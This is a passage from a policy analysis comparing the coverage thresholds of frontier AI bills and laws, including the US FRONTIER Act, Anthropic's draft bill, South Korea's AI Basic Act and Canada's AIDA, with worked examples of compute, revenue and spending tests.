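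In April 2024 four senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, published a framework on extreme AI risks. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The second condition excluded models such as a very large climate model. Small specialised models were also excluded, because even a model built for bioengineering had to exceed 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14110 had set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data.

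The framework led to S. 5616, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which the four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced on 19 December 2024. The bill kept the framework's figure of 10^26 operations and proposed a new office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models before release. It expired when the Congress ended two weeks later, and Romney left the Senate at the same time.

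Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill covered models based on compute alone, again above 10^26 operations, so a start-up with one such model would have had the same duties as Google, regardless of revenue or spending. Developers would have had to submit these models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release or pay at least $1 million a day. Capability mattered only in the tests, which were to look for dangers such as loss of control. The Senate has not voted on the bill.

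### The draft of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on AI policy. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) used two revenue thresholds, both for the preceding calendar year and both counting affiliates:

- A **frontier developer** has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations and had more than $50 million in gross revenue.
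- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that had more than $500 million.

The draft's upper threshold was the same as California's. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, expected it to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The lower threshold was new and would have completely exempted a start-up with a frontier model and revenue of $20 million, which has light duties under SB 53.

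The draft would require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the government, to check whether they followed the framework and whether it was good enough. Smaller frontier developers would only have to publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents, according to the draft's *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

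The draft also covered cybersecurity, education and the labour market, so as a single bill it could have gone to up to eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors split it up. The House Science Committee approved its share of the bills in July, while the rules for frontier developers went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act.

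### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) create three tiers:

- A **frontier developer** has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It needs no minimum revenue.
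- A **large frontier developer** also had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in "AI-related development expenditures" over the preceding 36 months.
- A **very large frontier developer** had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such expenditures over the same period.

Each money test is a joint test, and both amounts include the company's affiliates. The higher tiers also have all the duties of the tiers below them:

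| Duty | Frontier developer | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are at imminent risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with the framework | No | Yes | Yes |
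| Report on risks from using its own models internally, normally every three months | No | Yes | Yes |
| Register with the Commerce Department and pay a fee | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safety measures are adequate | No | No | Yes |

The last row contains the most demanding duty. The annual auditor checks whether a company did what its framework promised, while the verification organisation judges whether those promises and the company's other safety measures are enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organisation must report at least every six months and has access to the company's unredacted records. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to a second *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

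The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding of danger. This power would cover frontier developers in every tier, but only the very large ones would have a licensed verifier that could alert the Secretary. For the others, the Secretary would rely mostly on incident reports and developers' disclosures.

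A smaller frontier developer would also face larger fines than under SB 53. The maximum in all three tiers is $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately. But its report on a new model could contain very little, because the only risk assessments it must include are those made under a safety framework, which a developer in the lowest tier doesn't need to have.

The bill's incident definition is broader than California's or New York's in one useful way, since it would count stolen model weights or loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt. The July bill dropped a provision in the June draft that also counted any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, which could have meant reporting every successful attempt to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules.

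The FRONTIER Act's tiers depend only on compute, revenue and spending, so Saxena's description of the Act as setting obligations "according to what a system can do" is wrong about what triggers them. Capability matters later, when a large developer assesses its models or the Secretary considers an emergency order. A dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would fall outside the Act entirely, and the government would need another legal authority to stop it.

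### What counts as spending

AI-related development expenditures are amounts "attributable to" developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. Failed experiments, researchers' salaries and research that never leads to a product should all count. This avoids the weakness of a cost test like SB 1047's, which counted the compute for one model but not the research behind it.

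The bill counts the full amount a company spends, whether the company expenses it immediately or spreads it over several years in its accounts. Suppose a lab buys $2 billion of chips solely for training and writes them off over five years. Its accounts would show $400 million a year, but the bill would count the whole $2 billion, so the lab would pass the expenditure threshold for the large tier at once. A company that rented chips would reach the threshold as it paid the rental fees.

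The word "attributable" is open to interpretation. Developers often use the same data centre to train models and to run finished models for customers, but the second use isn't on the list of counted activities. A company with $1.5 billion in data-centre costs and no other AI spending would be in the large tier if it attributed 70% of those costs to development ($1.05 billion), but below it if it attributed 60% ($900 million). Outsiders would have trouble checking the split, since even the mandatory registration statement would contain only names, addresses, owners and contacts.

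The 36-month window moves forward each month, whereas California's test uses the previous calendar year. A new lab that spends $50 million a month on development from January 2027 would reach $1 billion at the end of August 2028. If it already had a frontier model and enough revenue, it would become a large frontier developer on 1 September and have 90 days to publish a framework. Under a calendar-year test, it would not become one until January 2029.

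A three-year total can also delay coverage. If a lab's revenue grew from $300 million to $1 billion to $3.5 billion in successive years, the total would be $4.8 billion, so the lab would be exempt from independent verification even if it had spent $30 billion on development in that time.

The definition of an affiliate appears to contain a mistake. It refers to companies that control one another "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A conglomerate could therefore argue that its AI lab's finances should be counted alone. This gap is almost certainly unintended and would be easy to fix before a company tries to use it.

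### Whom the switch from revenue affects

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed the Advanced AI Framework, which also includes a spending test. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework would cover a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The framework joins its money conditions with "or", while the FRONTIER Act uses "and".

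The table applies the tests to five invented companies. Each has a model above 10^26 operations, which is treated here as also meeting Anthropic's "very large" condition. Each company's revenue and spending have stayed constant for three years.

| Company | Revenue per year | AI development spending per year | SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
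| Leading lab | $4 billion, all from AI | $5 billion | Upper tier | Upper tier | Very large | Covered |
| Research lab with few sales | $20 million | $1.5 billion | Lower tier | Exempt | Large | Covered |
| Research lab with no sales | None | $1.5 billion | Lower tier | Exempt | Lowest tier | Covered |
| Start-up | $20 million | $100 million | Lower tier | Exempt | Lowest tier | Exempt |
| Software company trying out AI | $2 billion, hardly any from AI | $150 million | Upper tier | Upper tier | Lowest tier | Exempt |

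The expenditure test mostly improves on the revenue test. It covers the research lab with few sales, which could easily be working on more dangerous models than the software company. It also places only light duties on the software company, which addresses the California working group's complaint that size tests cover large companies from other industries.

Because a developer must meet both the spending and revenue conditions to be covered, the research lab with no sales would be exempt from the safety framework and audit requirements. Yet it spends as much as the lab with a few customers, and its models are, as far as anyone knows, equally dangerous. The revenue condition of $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year, protects hardly any companies that need it, because a start-up spending less than $1 billion would already be exempt. Removing the condition would solve the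 problem without affecting ordinary start-ups.

A developer could also train a frontier model and stay well below the $1 billion expenditure threshold. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, or about a seventh of the threshold. A company that trains one such model every few years might never reach the large tier, even counting research and salaries. As in California, a lab that spent $20 billion on models trained with just under 10^26 operations each would have no duties.

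### Why the sponsors changed the test

The sponsors have not publicly explained the change, and the official summary of the FRONTIER Act gives the new amounts but no reasons for them. Obernolte said the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and his co-sponsor Scott Franklin spoke of a "handful of companies". That focus would explain higher thresholds, but a higher revenue threshold could also have achieved it.

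The best explanation may be that spending is a more direct sign of how serious a company is about building advanced AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate large AI developers rather than particular models gives this explanation some support, as does Anthropic's framework from the month before, but neither is evidence of who influenced the text. The joint test differs from Anthropic's alternative test in an important way, so the drafters at least didn't copy it.

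The July bill eased the verification requirement for some developers. The June draft required independent verification of any frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in a year. The July bill requires it only of those with revenue above $5 billion over three years, an average of about $1.7 billion a year, and $10 billion in spending. A lab with annual revenue of $1 billion and development spending of $2 billion would therefore have needed verification under the June draft, but only the simpler compliance audit under the July bill. Very small frontier developers were worse off because the July bill removed their exemption.

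### Thresholds that can only go up

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would administer the act. Under section 3(f), that official could "increase" the compute threshold and the amounts in both money tests by regulation, but could not lower them. Changes could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, and the Under Secretary would have to review the figures at least every two years.

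In those reviews, the Under Secretary must aim to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't, taking account of better algorithms and hardware, development costs and inflation. These criteria fit badly with a power only to raise thresholds. They support raising the dollar amounts for inflation, but also lowering the compute threshold as algorithms improve.

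At the nine-month halving rate cited earlier, a model trained with about 6 × 10^24 operations in July 2029 would match one trained with 10^26 in July 2026. If such models turned out to be dangerous, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover them and would have to ask Congress for a new law. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold, and the agency in SB 1047 could have done the same with that bill's compute figure.

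The ban on the regulator lowering the compute threshold looks excessive, because the expenditure test already protects small companies from the heavier duties. A lower threshold would mostly add companies that only had to publish a short report and disclose incidents. There are still reasonable arguments for the ban. Start-ups could be sure that no official would extend the law to them, and elected legislators would decide on any expansion. The pressure may well be to raise the threshold anyway, since models above 10^26 will become more common, as Epoch AI's forecast of over 200 by 2030 suggests.

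Raising the dollar thresholds would move developers into a lower tier, where they would keep some duties. Raising the compute threshold instead would remove companies from the act altogether, including very large ones, because every tier requires a frontier model.

### Pre-emption and the states' triggers

The one-way power would have mattered more because the July bill would also have largely prevented states from setting lower thresholds of their own. It would have done so through pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. Section 9(b) would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the clause was aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

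Section 9(b) would probably have stopped New York from restoring its clause on distilled models and California from covering models above 10^25 operations, at least for safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. The federal regulator couldn't have lowered the threshold either, so the gap would have stayed until Congress acted. If the Under Secretary had raised the compute threshold, a developer might have escaped the federal rules while remaining protected from new state ones.

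The June draft went further in one respect, because it would have overridden any state law specifically about developing AI models. That provision would have expired after three years, while the summary of the July bill mentions no expiry date.

Utah tried to join the other states with HB 286, which covered developers with models above 10^26 operations and placed the heaviest duties on those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The White House called the bill "unfixable" in February 2026, and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would have barred the core of this bill too, but the bill's child-protection plans for chatbots could have survived because the act leaves states free to protect minors.

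In November Trahan proposed to replace section 9(b) with a "floor" that would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does and would override weaker laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. The laws are hard to compare because their triggers differ. California imposes full duties on the software company in the table and light ones on the research lab with few sales, while the FRONTIER Act does the reverse. A state law that applied above 10^25 operations but required only a short report would cover more developers than the federal law but require less of the largest.

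A court could compare the state and federal laws duty by duty and company by company, in which case a state could always cover models that the federal law missed, and the federal trigger would become a minimum. If the court instead compared each law as a whole, a state might lose its lower threshold because its audit rules were weaker than the federal ones. It is unclear from the published summaries which comparison would apply.

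### The dispute over 10^25

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a leaked bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. CNA reports that Anthropic confirmed the draft was its own and told Reuters that the draft put the Advanced AI Framework into legislative form.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the draft on X the next day. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), his reason was that the draft classified models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. That threshold would match the EU's for presuming systemic risk and be a tenth of the usual American one. However, the figure comes from Sacks's account, and CNA and Baker Botts describe the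 draft's other provisions without mentioning a compute figure.

Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, where he argues that fixed compliance costs burden small developers more and so favour the large labs. The article puts leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. That is plausible for late 2026, but the largest training run with a public estimate, Grok 4's, used about half that.

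Whether Sacks is right about start-ups depends on whether the draft keeps the money test in Anthropic's framework, which he doesn't mention. Baker Botts describes the test as part of the June framework but does not say whether the draft includes it. Training a model with 10^25 operations costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. Many start-ups can raise that much, so a test based on compute alone would cover many of them, and more as chips get cheaper. With the money test, a start-up would also need more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending a year to be covered. Hardly any company that meets either condition is a start-up in the usual sense, and cheaper chips alone wouldn't extend the law to those that meet neither.

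24/7 Wall St.'s own summary goes further than the quoted post, claiming that the draft could cover start-ups "far below that scale". A threshold of 10^25 can't cover a company whose models all fall below it. It could cover the company later if its models grew, which is presumably what Sacks meant by "eventually".

The case for a lower threshold is that strong models no longer need 10^26 operations. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both Chinese open-weight models, may fall between 10^25 and 10^26. A threshold of 10^25 would cover such models, and a financial test could still exempt small developers. Even that threshold would not have covered DeepSeek-V3, which used less compute.

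Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a response to critics from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino identified four main criticisms, and the compute threshold wasn't one of them. He did discuss "risk thresholds", but these set how much harm counts as a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). He said the draft had taken them from California law and that it was "probably time" to reconsider them.

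Most of the criticism he was answering came from people who thought the draft was too weak. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Only the Commerce Department could act under the draft, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order a halt first and defend the order afterwards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

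The draft could therefore cover a broader range of models than the FRONTIER Act but give the government less power over them. Sacks objected to the broader coverage, while the safety advocates objected to the weaker powers. On 20 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic would revise the draft. The changes Cimino announced concern pre-emption, incident reports and outside evaluators, and would not address Sacks's objection.

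### The FRONTIER Act in December 2026

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Instead, Trahan began rewriting the bill after the midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the next Congress. She released a summary of her changes on 19 November but had not published the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

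Besides the new approach to pre-emption, her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

None of these reported changes affects the tiers. The duties on recursive self-improvement would depend on what a company does with its models, but nothing in the accounts suggests that recursive self-improvement alone would bring a company under the act. If those duties apply only above 10^26 operations, a lab could automate much of its research with a smaller model without being subject to them. That gap would be worth closing, because a company could use such a model to make its next one both smaller and more capable.

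Without Obernolte, Trahan would lack the bill's Republican author, which matters because President Trump can still veto legislation. The Trump administration has opposed a state bill with a very similar trigger, though it may have objected mainly to a state making the rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan support for rules on frontier developers but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

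H.R. 9925 will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new members take office on 3 January 2027. Trahan would then have to introduce her version as a new bill, and could reconsider the 10^26 figure and the ban on lowering it.

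## South Korea's AI Basic Act: separate tracks for compute and for high-impact use

South Korea has had a national AI law since 22 January 2026, when its AI Basic Act took effect, about thirteen months after the National Assembly passed it. Most of the act promotes the AI industry, but Articles 31 to 36 regulate it. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, divides these rules into three tracks, each with its own trigger:

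| Track | What brings a system under it | Who has the duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (Article 32) | At least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, plus two further criteria | The developer, or a company that substantially modifies the system | Manage risks over the system's whole life, respond to incidents, report to the ministry |
| High impact (Articles 33 to 35) | Use in a listed field, with a potentially significant effect on life, safety or fundamental rights | The developer and the company offering the service | Risk plan, explanations, user protection, human oversight, records |
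| Transparency (Article 31) | Generative or high-impact AI in a product or service | The company offering it to users | Tell users in advance, label generated content |

The act leaves most of the detail to subordinate rules. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a hierarchy of act, presidential decree, ministerial notices and non-binding guidelines. The compute threshold is in the decree, so the government can raise or lower it without a vote in the National Assembly. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold, and the FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise its threshold but not lower it.

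### The three criteria of the compute track

Article 32 applies to what the ministry calls "high-performance" AI. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), from a Korean law firm, places the criteria in Article 24 of the final decree. BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, sets them out in full. A system comes under Article 32 if:

- its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP;
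- it applies state-of-the-art AI technology in its construction and operation;
- it risks causing widespread and serious effects on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

BSA and Eichen agree that a system must meet all three criteria. Several English accounts, including Eichen's, wrongly give the first figure as operations per second. That speed would be a million times the American cluster threshold and far beyond any existing computer.

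A system must meet every criterion, so the second and third can only exclude systems that meet the compute threshold. A capable model below 10^26 FLOP stays outside Article 32 however dangerous it is, whereas the European Commission can designate such a model under the EU's act. An outdated model above the threshold would also fall outside Article 32, because it would fail the state-of-the-art criterion. In the EU, its developer would have to rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

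The two extra criteria have no number or benchmark, and the developer applies them first. According to Eichen, the developer must submit its safety documents within three months of determining that its system meets the criteria. A developer that decides its system doesn't meet them has nothing to submit, so the ministry may never learn of a doubtful case.

Company size makes no difference here. The start-up with revenue of $20 million and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have the same duties as Google if both of their models met the other criteria. The act does have a size test, but only to determine which foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* gives three alternative thresholds:

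- 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in total revenue the year before;
- 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in revenue from AI services;
- an average of one million daily users in Korea over three months.

### Which operations count

The ministry's safety notice is supposed to explain how to count compute and carry out the duties, but it was still a draft in August 2026. BSA reports that the draft counts all training-related operations, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning, but lets developers exclude those that did not "substantially contribute" to an actual improvement in performance.

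The draft doesn't define a substantial contribution, which could matter near the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in total, of which 2 × 10^25 went into a round of training that barely improved the model. If the developer may exclude that round, its total falls to 9 × 10^25 and Article 32 doesn't apply.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model could also cross the threshold by accident. Under the draft, a company whose "substantial modification" brings a system within Article 32 takes on all the duties. Suppose a company spends about $8.5 million (at $2 per chip-hour) on 6 × 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25. The total is 1.01 × 10^26, just over the threshold. BSA reasonably objects that the company would have to assess risks from the original training, about which it may know very little, while the original developer would have no duties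 because its own model was below the threshold. California avoids this problem by requiring a frontier developer to have used the 10^26 operations itself.

BSA also wants the notice to apply Article 32 to models instead of systems. One language model can be part of hundreds of systems, such as chatbots and translation tools, that all share its training compute. CCIA, the American technology trade group that also commented on SB 53, warned that companies would have to repeat nearly the same risk assessment for each system.

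The duties resemble those in other laws. Eichen reports that the developer must identify and reduce risks, have a group independent of its development and business teams assess them, and update its records of identified risks every quarter. It must report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it, then report its first response within seven days and the outcome within 15 days. California usually allows 15 days for the first report.

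### Why 10^26, and whether any model had reached it

The ministry explained its choice of compute threshold at a briefing on 17 September 2025. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reports that the threshold reflects a US national security memorandum and is less strict than the EU's 10^25. By then Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, which introduced the threshold, but California was about to adopt it.

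The ministry seems to have wanted a high threshold. The draft decree is described as "minimum necessary regulation" in Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*.

At the same briefing, the ministry said that no model in Korea or abroad met the standard yet, though it expected some to do so soon. If the ministry meant the compute threshold, Epoch AI's published estimates contradict that statement. They put both Grok-3 and Grok 4, which xAI had released before the briefing, well above 10^26 FLOP. These are outside estimates, but the Grok-3 estimate would have to be more than four times too high for the model to fall below the threshold.

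The statement could be right if the ministry meant all three criteria, although the newspaper mentions only the compute figure. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the government repeated the claim when the act took effect. To exclude Grok 4, officials would have had to conclude that one of the leading models of 2025 did not use state-of-the-art technology or did not risk widespread and serious effects. No such assessment appears to be public. Officials may have relied on developers' disclosures, which rarely include training compute.

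### The high-impact track

The second track depends on where a company uses a system. The listed fields are:

- energy;
- drinking water;
- health care;
- medical devices;
- nuclear power;
- biometric analysis in criminal investigations;
- decisions with major consequences for individuals, such as hiring and lending;
- transport;
- public services;
- primary and secondary education.

If a system is used in one of these fields, the company must then assess whether it could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights, using criteria that the guidelines set for each field. For medical devices, the answer depends on the device's class under a separate law on digital medical products. For decisions about individuals, the criteria Eichen lists are whether life or safety is at risk, whether the decision greatly changes someone's rights, and whether the person could recover from the harm.

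Human review is often the most important factor in deciding whether a system is high-impact. A system is generally not high-impact if a person with the proper authority seriously examines its output and makes the final decision, but it probably is if the review is a formality.

The high-impact track can cover models too small for any compute threshold in this field, such as those of the hypothetical bank, whose largest model took 10^22 FLOP to train. In Korea, the bank would probably have high-impact duties if the model rejected loan applications automatically, but not if a loan officer reviewed each application and could overrule the model. This gives the bank a good reason to keep a person in charge, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the officer really reviewed each application or just approved the model's decision.

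In January 2026 the government said that no domestic service was high-impact, but that level 4 self-driving vehicles, which need no driver under set conditions, might be in future. According to Jie, the category covers only fully automated systems. As Eichen describes the guidelines, however, they can also cover a system whose human reviewer approves everything. At least one Korean employer or lender probably has such a system.

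Companies with high-impact systems must plan for risks, explain results where technically feasible, protect users, keep humans in control and retain records for five years. They must also publish the main points of these measures. Under Article 35, they need only make an effort to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, but Shin & Kim note that government agencies must prioritize products with such an assessment.

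### When both tracks apply

*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, points out that one system can fall under both tracks. Suppose a small company builds a hospital triage tool on a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP that meets the other two criteria of Article 32. The model's developer has the Article 32 duties, and the company has high-impact duties if doctors largely follow the tool's ranking of patients.

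The company might also take on the Article 32 duties. According to Eichen, the guidelines give integration with a high-impact system as an example of a substantial modification that can shift responsibility downstream. The draft notice, as BSA describes it, seems narrower, because it concerns modifications that bring a system within Article 32, and this model was already within it. The final notice should settle whether the duties shift, since a hospital software company can hardly manage the risks of training a frontier model.

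### Asking the ministry for a ruling

A company that is unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT. CCIA describes the procedure in the September 2025 draft of the decree. The ministry considers:

- the field in which the company uses the system;
- the impact, severity and frequency of risks to life, physical safety and basic rights, and the particular features of the field;
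- the company's own review;
- the advice of an expert committee, if the ministry consulted one;
- other data that the ministry considers necessary.

The ministry has 30 days to answer a company's request for review and can take 30 more for a complicated case. The company then has ten days to request a second review, and the ministry must consult the expert committee and reply within another 30 days. The whole process can take 100 days. CCIA asked for a faster procedure for clearly harmless systems, or protection from liability for companies that reasonably went ahead while waiting.

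Even a favourable answer offers limited protection because, according to Eichen, it is administrative guidance and does not bind a court. The procedure also covers only the high-impact track. None of the published accounts describes an equivalent ruling on whether a model is "state of the art" under Article 32, where companies have less guidance.

### Too blunt or too weak

CCIA wanted the ministry to drop the compute threshold and judge systems by their capabilities. It cited DeepSeek-V3, which it considered as capable as models the rule would cover. It also argued that the threshold would mostly affect American companies and spare Korean and Chinese ones, which could conflict with Korea's trade commitments. It conceded that the duties were "not onerous" and matched what the industry already did voluntarily.

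The point about DeepSeek-V3 is correct. The discrimination argument is weaker, because the threshold applies to any company that trains a large enough model and would cover Chinese and Korean developers as their training runs grew. CCIA's fallback proposal has a more serious problem, because it would exclude all fine-tuned models, and developers fine-tune nearly every chatbot before releasing it. Read literally, the rule would cover the raw model but not the product people use.

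ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, from another Washington think tank, also rejects compute as a measure of risk. It proposes that Korea's AI Safety Institute test systems after release, because a model can behave differently in a hospital than in a laboratory. Testing after release suits the high-impact track, where a regulator can correct a biased lending system after finding the fault. It is much less suited to the compute track, because it may come too late to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon.

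ITIF also objects to the paperwork in the high-impact track and proposes measurable performance standards for each sector. Lee cites a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups in which 98% did not feel ready to comply.

Other critics thought the act did too little. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min argued that very few models would ever meet a threshold ten times higher than the EU's. That looks doubtful because Epoch AI forecasts rapid growth in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP, although the other two criteria may exclude some of them. Min also criticized the ministry for not using its power to add high-impact fields by decree. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* reports the same criticism of the November draft.

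The critics' best argument is that the penalties are weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which buys roughly 10,000 chip-hours at $2 each. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. The ministry also can't fine a developer directly for neglecting Article 32. ITIF lists only three finable violations: failing to appoint a representative, failing to notify users, and disobeying a corrective order. The ministry would therefore have to order the developer to comply first. Cooley, a law firm, says the ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety, which should worry a large company far more than the fine.

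### What changed before the act took effect

The ministry published its first draft decree on 8 September 2025 and a revised one on 12 November, with public comments open until 22 December. The compute figure stayed at 10^26, and the ministry added no high-impact fields.

The main change to the trigger was that the final decree includes the other two criteria. Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* explains that the September text combined 10^26 FLOP with criteria that the minister would announce separately. CCIA had asked the ministry to move all three criteria into the binding decree. Now that they are there, the ministry can't change them just by issuing a new notice, although their wording is still vague.

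The grace period also became more lenient. In September the ministry planned to suspend fines for at least a year but still allow investigations and corrective orders. By the time the act took effect, it had also suspended investigations except in very serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. Shin & Kim say the suspension also covers corrective orders, while Eichen says the ministry can still issue them. The grace period lasts until at least 22 January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it.

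### The first year

The ministry spent much of 2026 advising companies through a help desk and reconsidering the act. In March it set up a working group of academics, industry associations and civil society organisations. BSA, which takes part in the group, expects it to examine whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion, whether Article 32 should apply to models or systems, and which companies should have the duties.

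The government proposed a set of amendments, due to take effect in July, without waiting for the group. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes measures on access to AI for disadvantaged groups and on public procurement, which support the act's aim of promoting AI.

In August, BSA asked the ministry to postpone the safety notice until the working group had finished, so that companies wouldn't build compliance systems around rules that might soon change. The argument is reasonable for the modification rule, which needs rewriting anyway. It is less convincing for the counting method, because a developer planning a training run near 10^26 FLOP needs to know now which operations count.

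## Canada's AIDA and Brazil's AI bill: obligations set by use

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) and Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 base most duties on where a company uses AI, as South Korea's high-impact track does, but they have no compute threshold alongside those duties, as South Korea has. Neither is law. AIDA lapsed in January 2025, and the Brazilian bill has been in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, since March 2025.

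### Canada's missing definition

The Canadian government tabled AIDA in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law. Most of AIDA's duties concerned "high-impact" systems. The law firm Deeth Williams Wall's marked-up copy, *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), shows that the original text defined these as systems that met criteria "established in the regulations". Companies would have had to assess for themselves whether their systems were high-impact, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains, but the government had not yet written the regulations that would set the criteria.

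Leaving the criteria to regulations would have let the government update them without a new law. It also meant that Parliament had to vote on duties without knowing whom they would cover. In a March 2023 debate recorded by openparliament.ca, the Green MP Elizabeth May called the definition a tautology and asked, "When will we know what the bill means?" According to The Logic, industry and civil society both found the bill too vague.

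The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, promised changes in September 2023. Two days later, opposition MPs stopped a committee hearing just after the Privacy Commissioner's opening remarks and demanded to see the changes, according to Tech Newsday's *Champagne squeezed to produce proposed amendments on privacy, AI bills* (2023). Champagne sent an outline in October and the full text in late November.

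### Seven classes of use

Under the amendments, published by the minister's department, ISED (2023), a system was high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell within a class listed in a schedule to the act:

- employment decisions, from recruitment to dismissal;
- decisions on whether an individual gets a service, of what type, at what cost and in what order;
- biometric identification, except to authenticate someone who has consented, and the use of biometric data to judge behaviour or state of mind;
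- moderation and ranking of content on search engines and social media;
- health care and emergency services, except medical devices, which already had their own rules;
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about individuals;
- police work.

The cabinet could add, change or remove classes by regulation. It would have to consider how severe and widespread the harm might be, who would suffer it, and whether another law already dealt with it, but none of these criteria was numerical.

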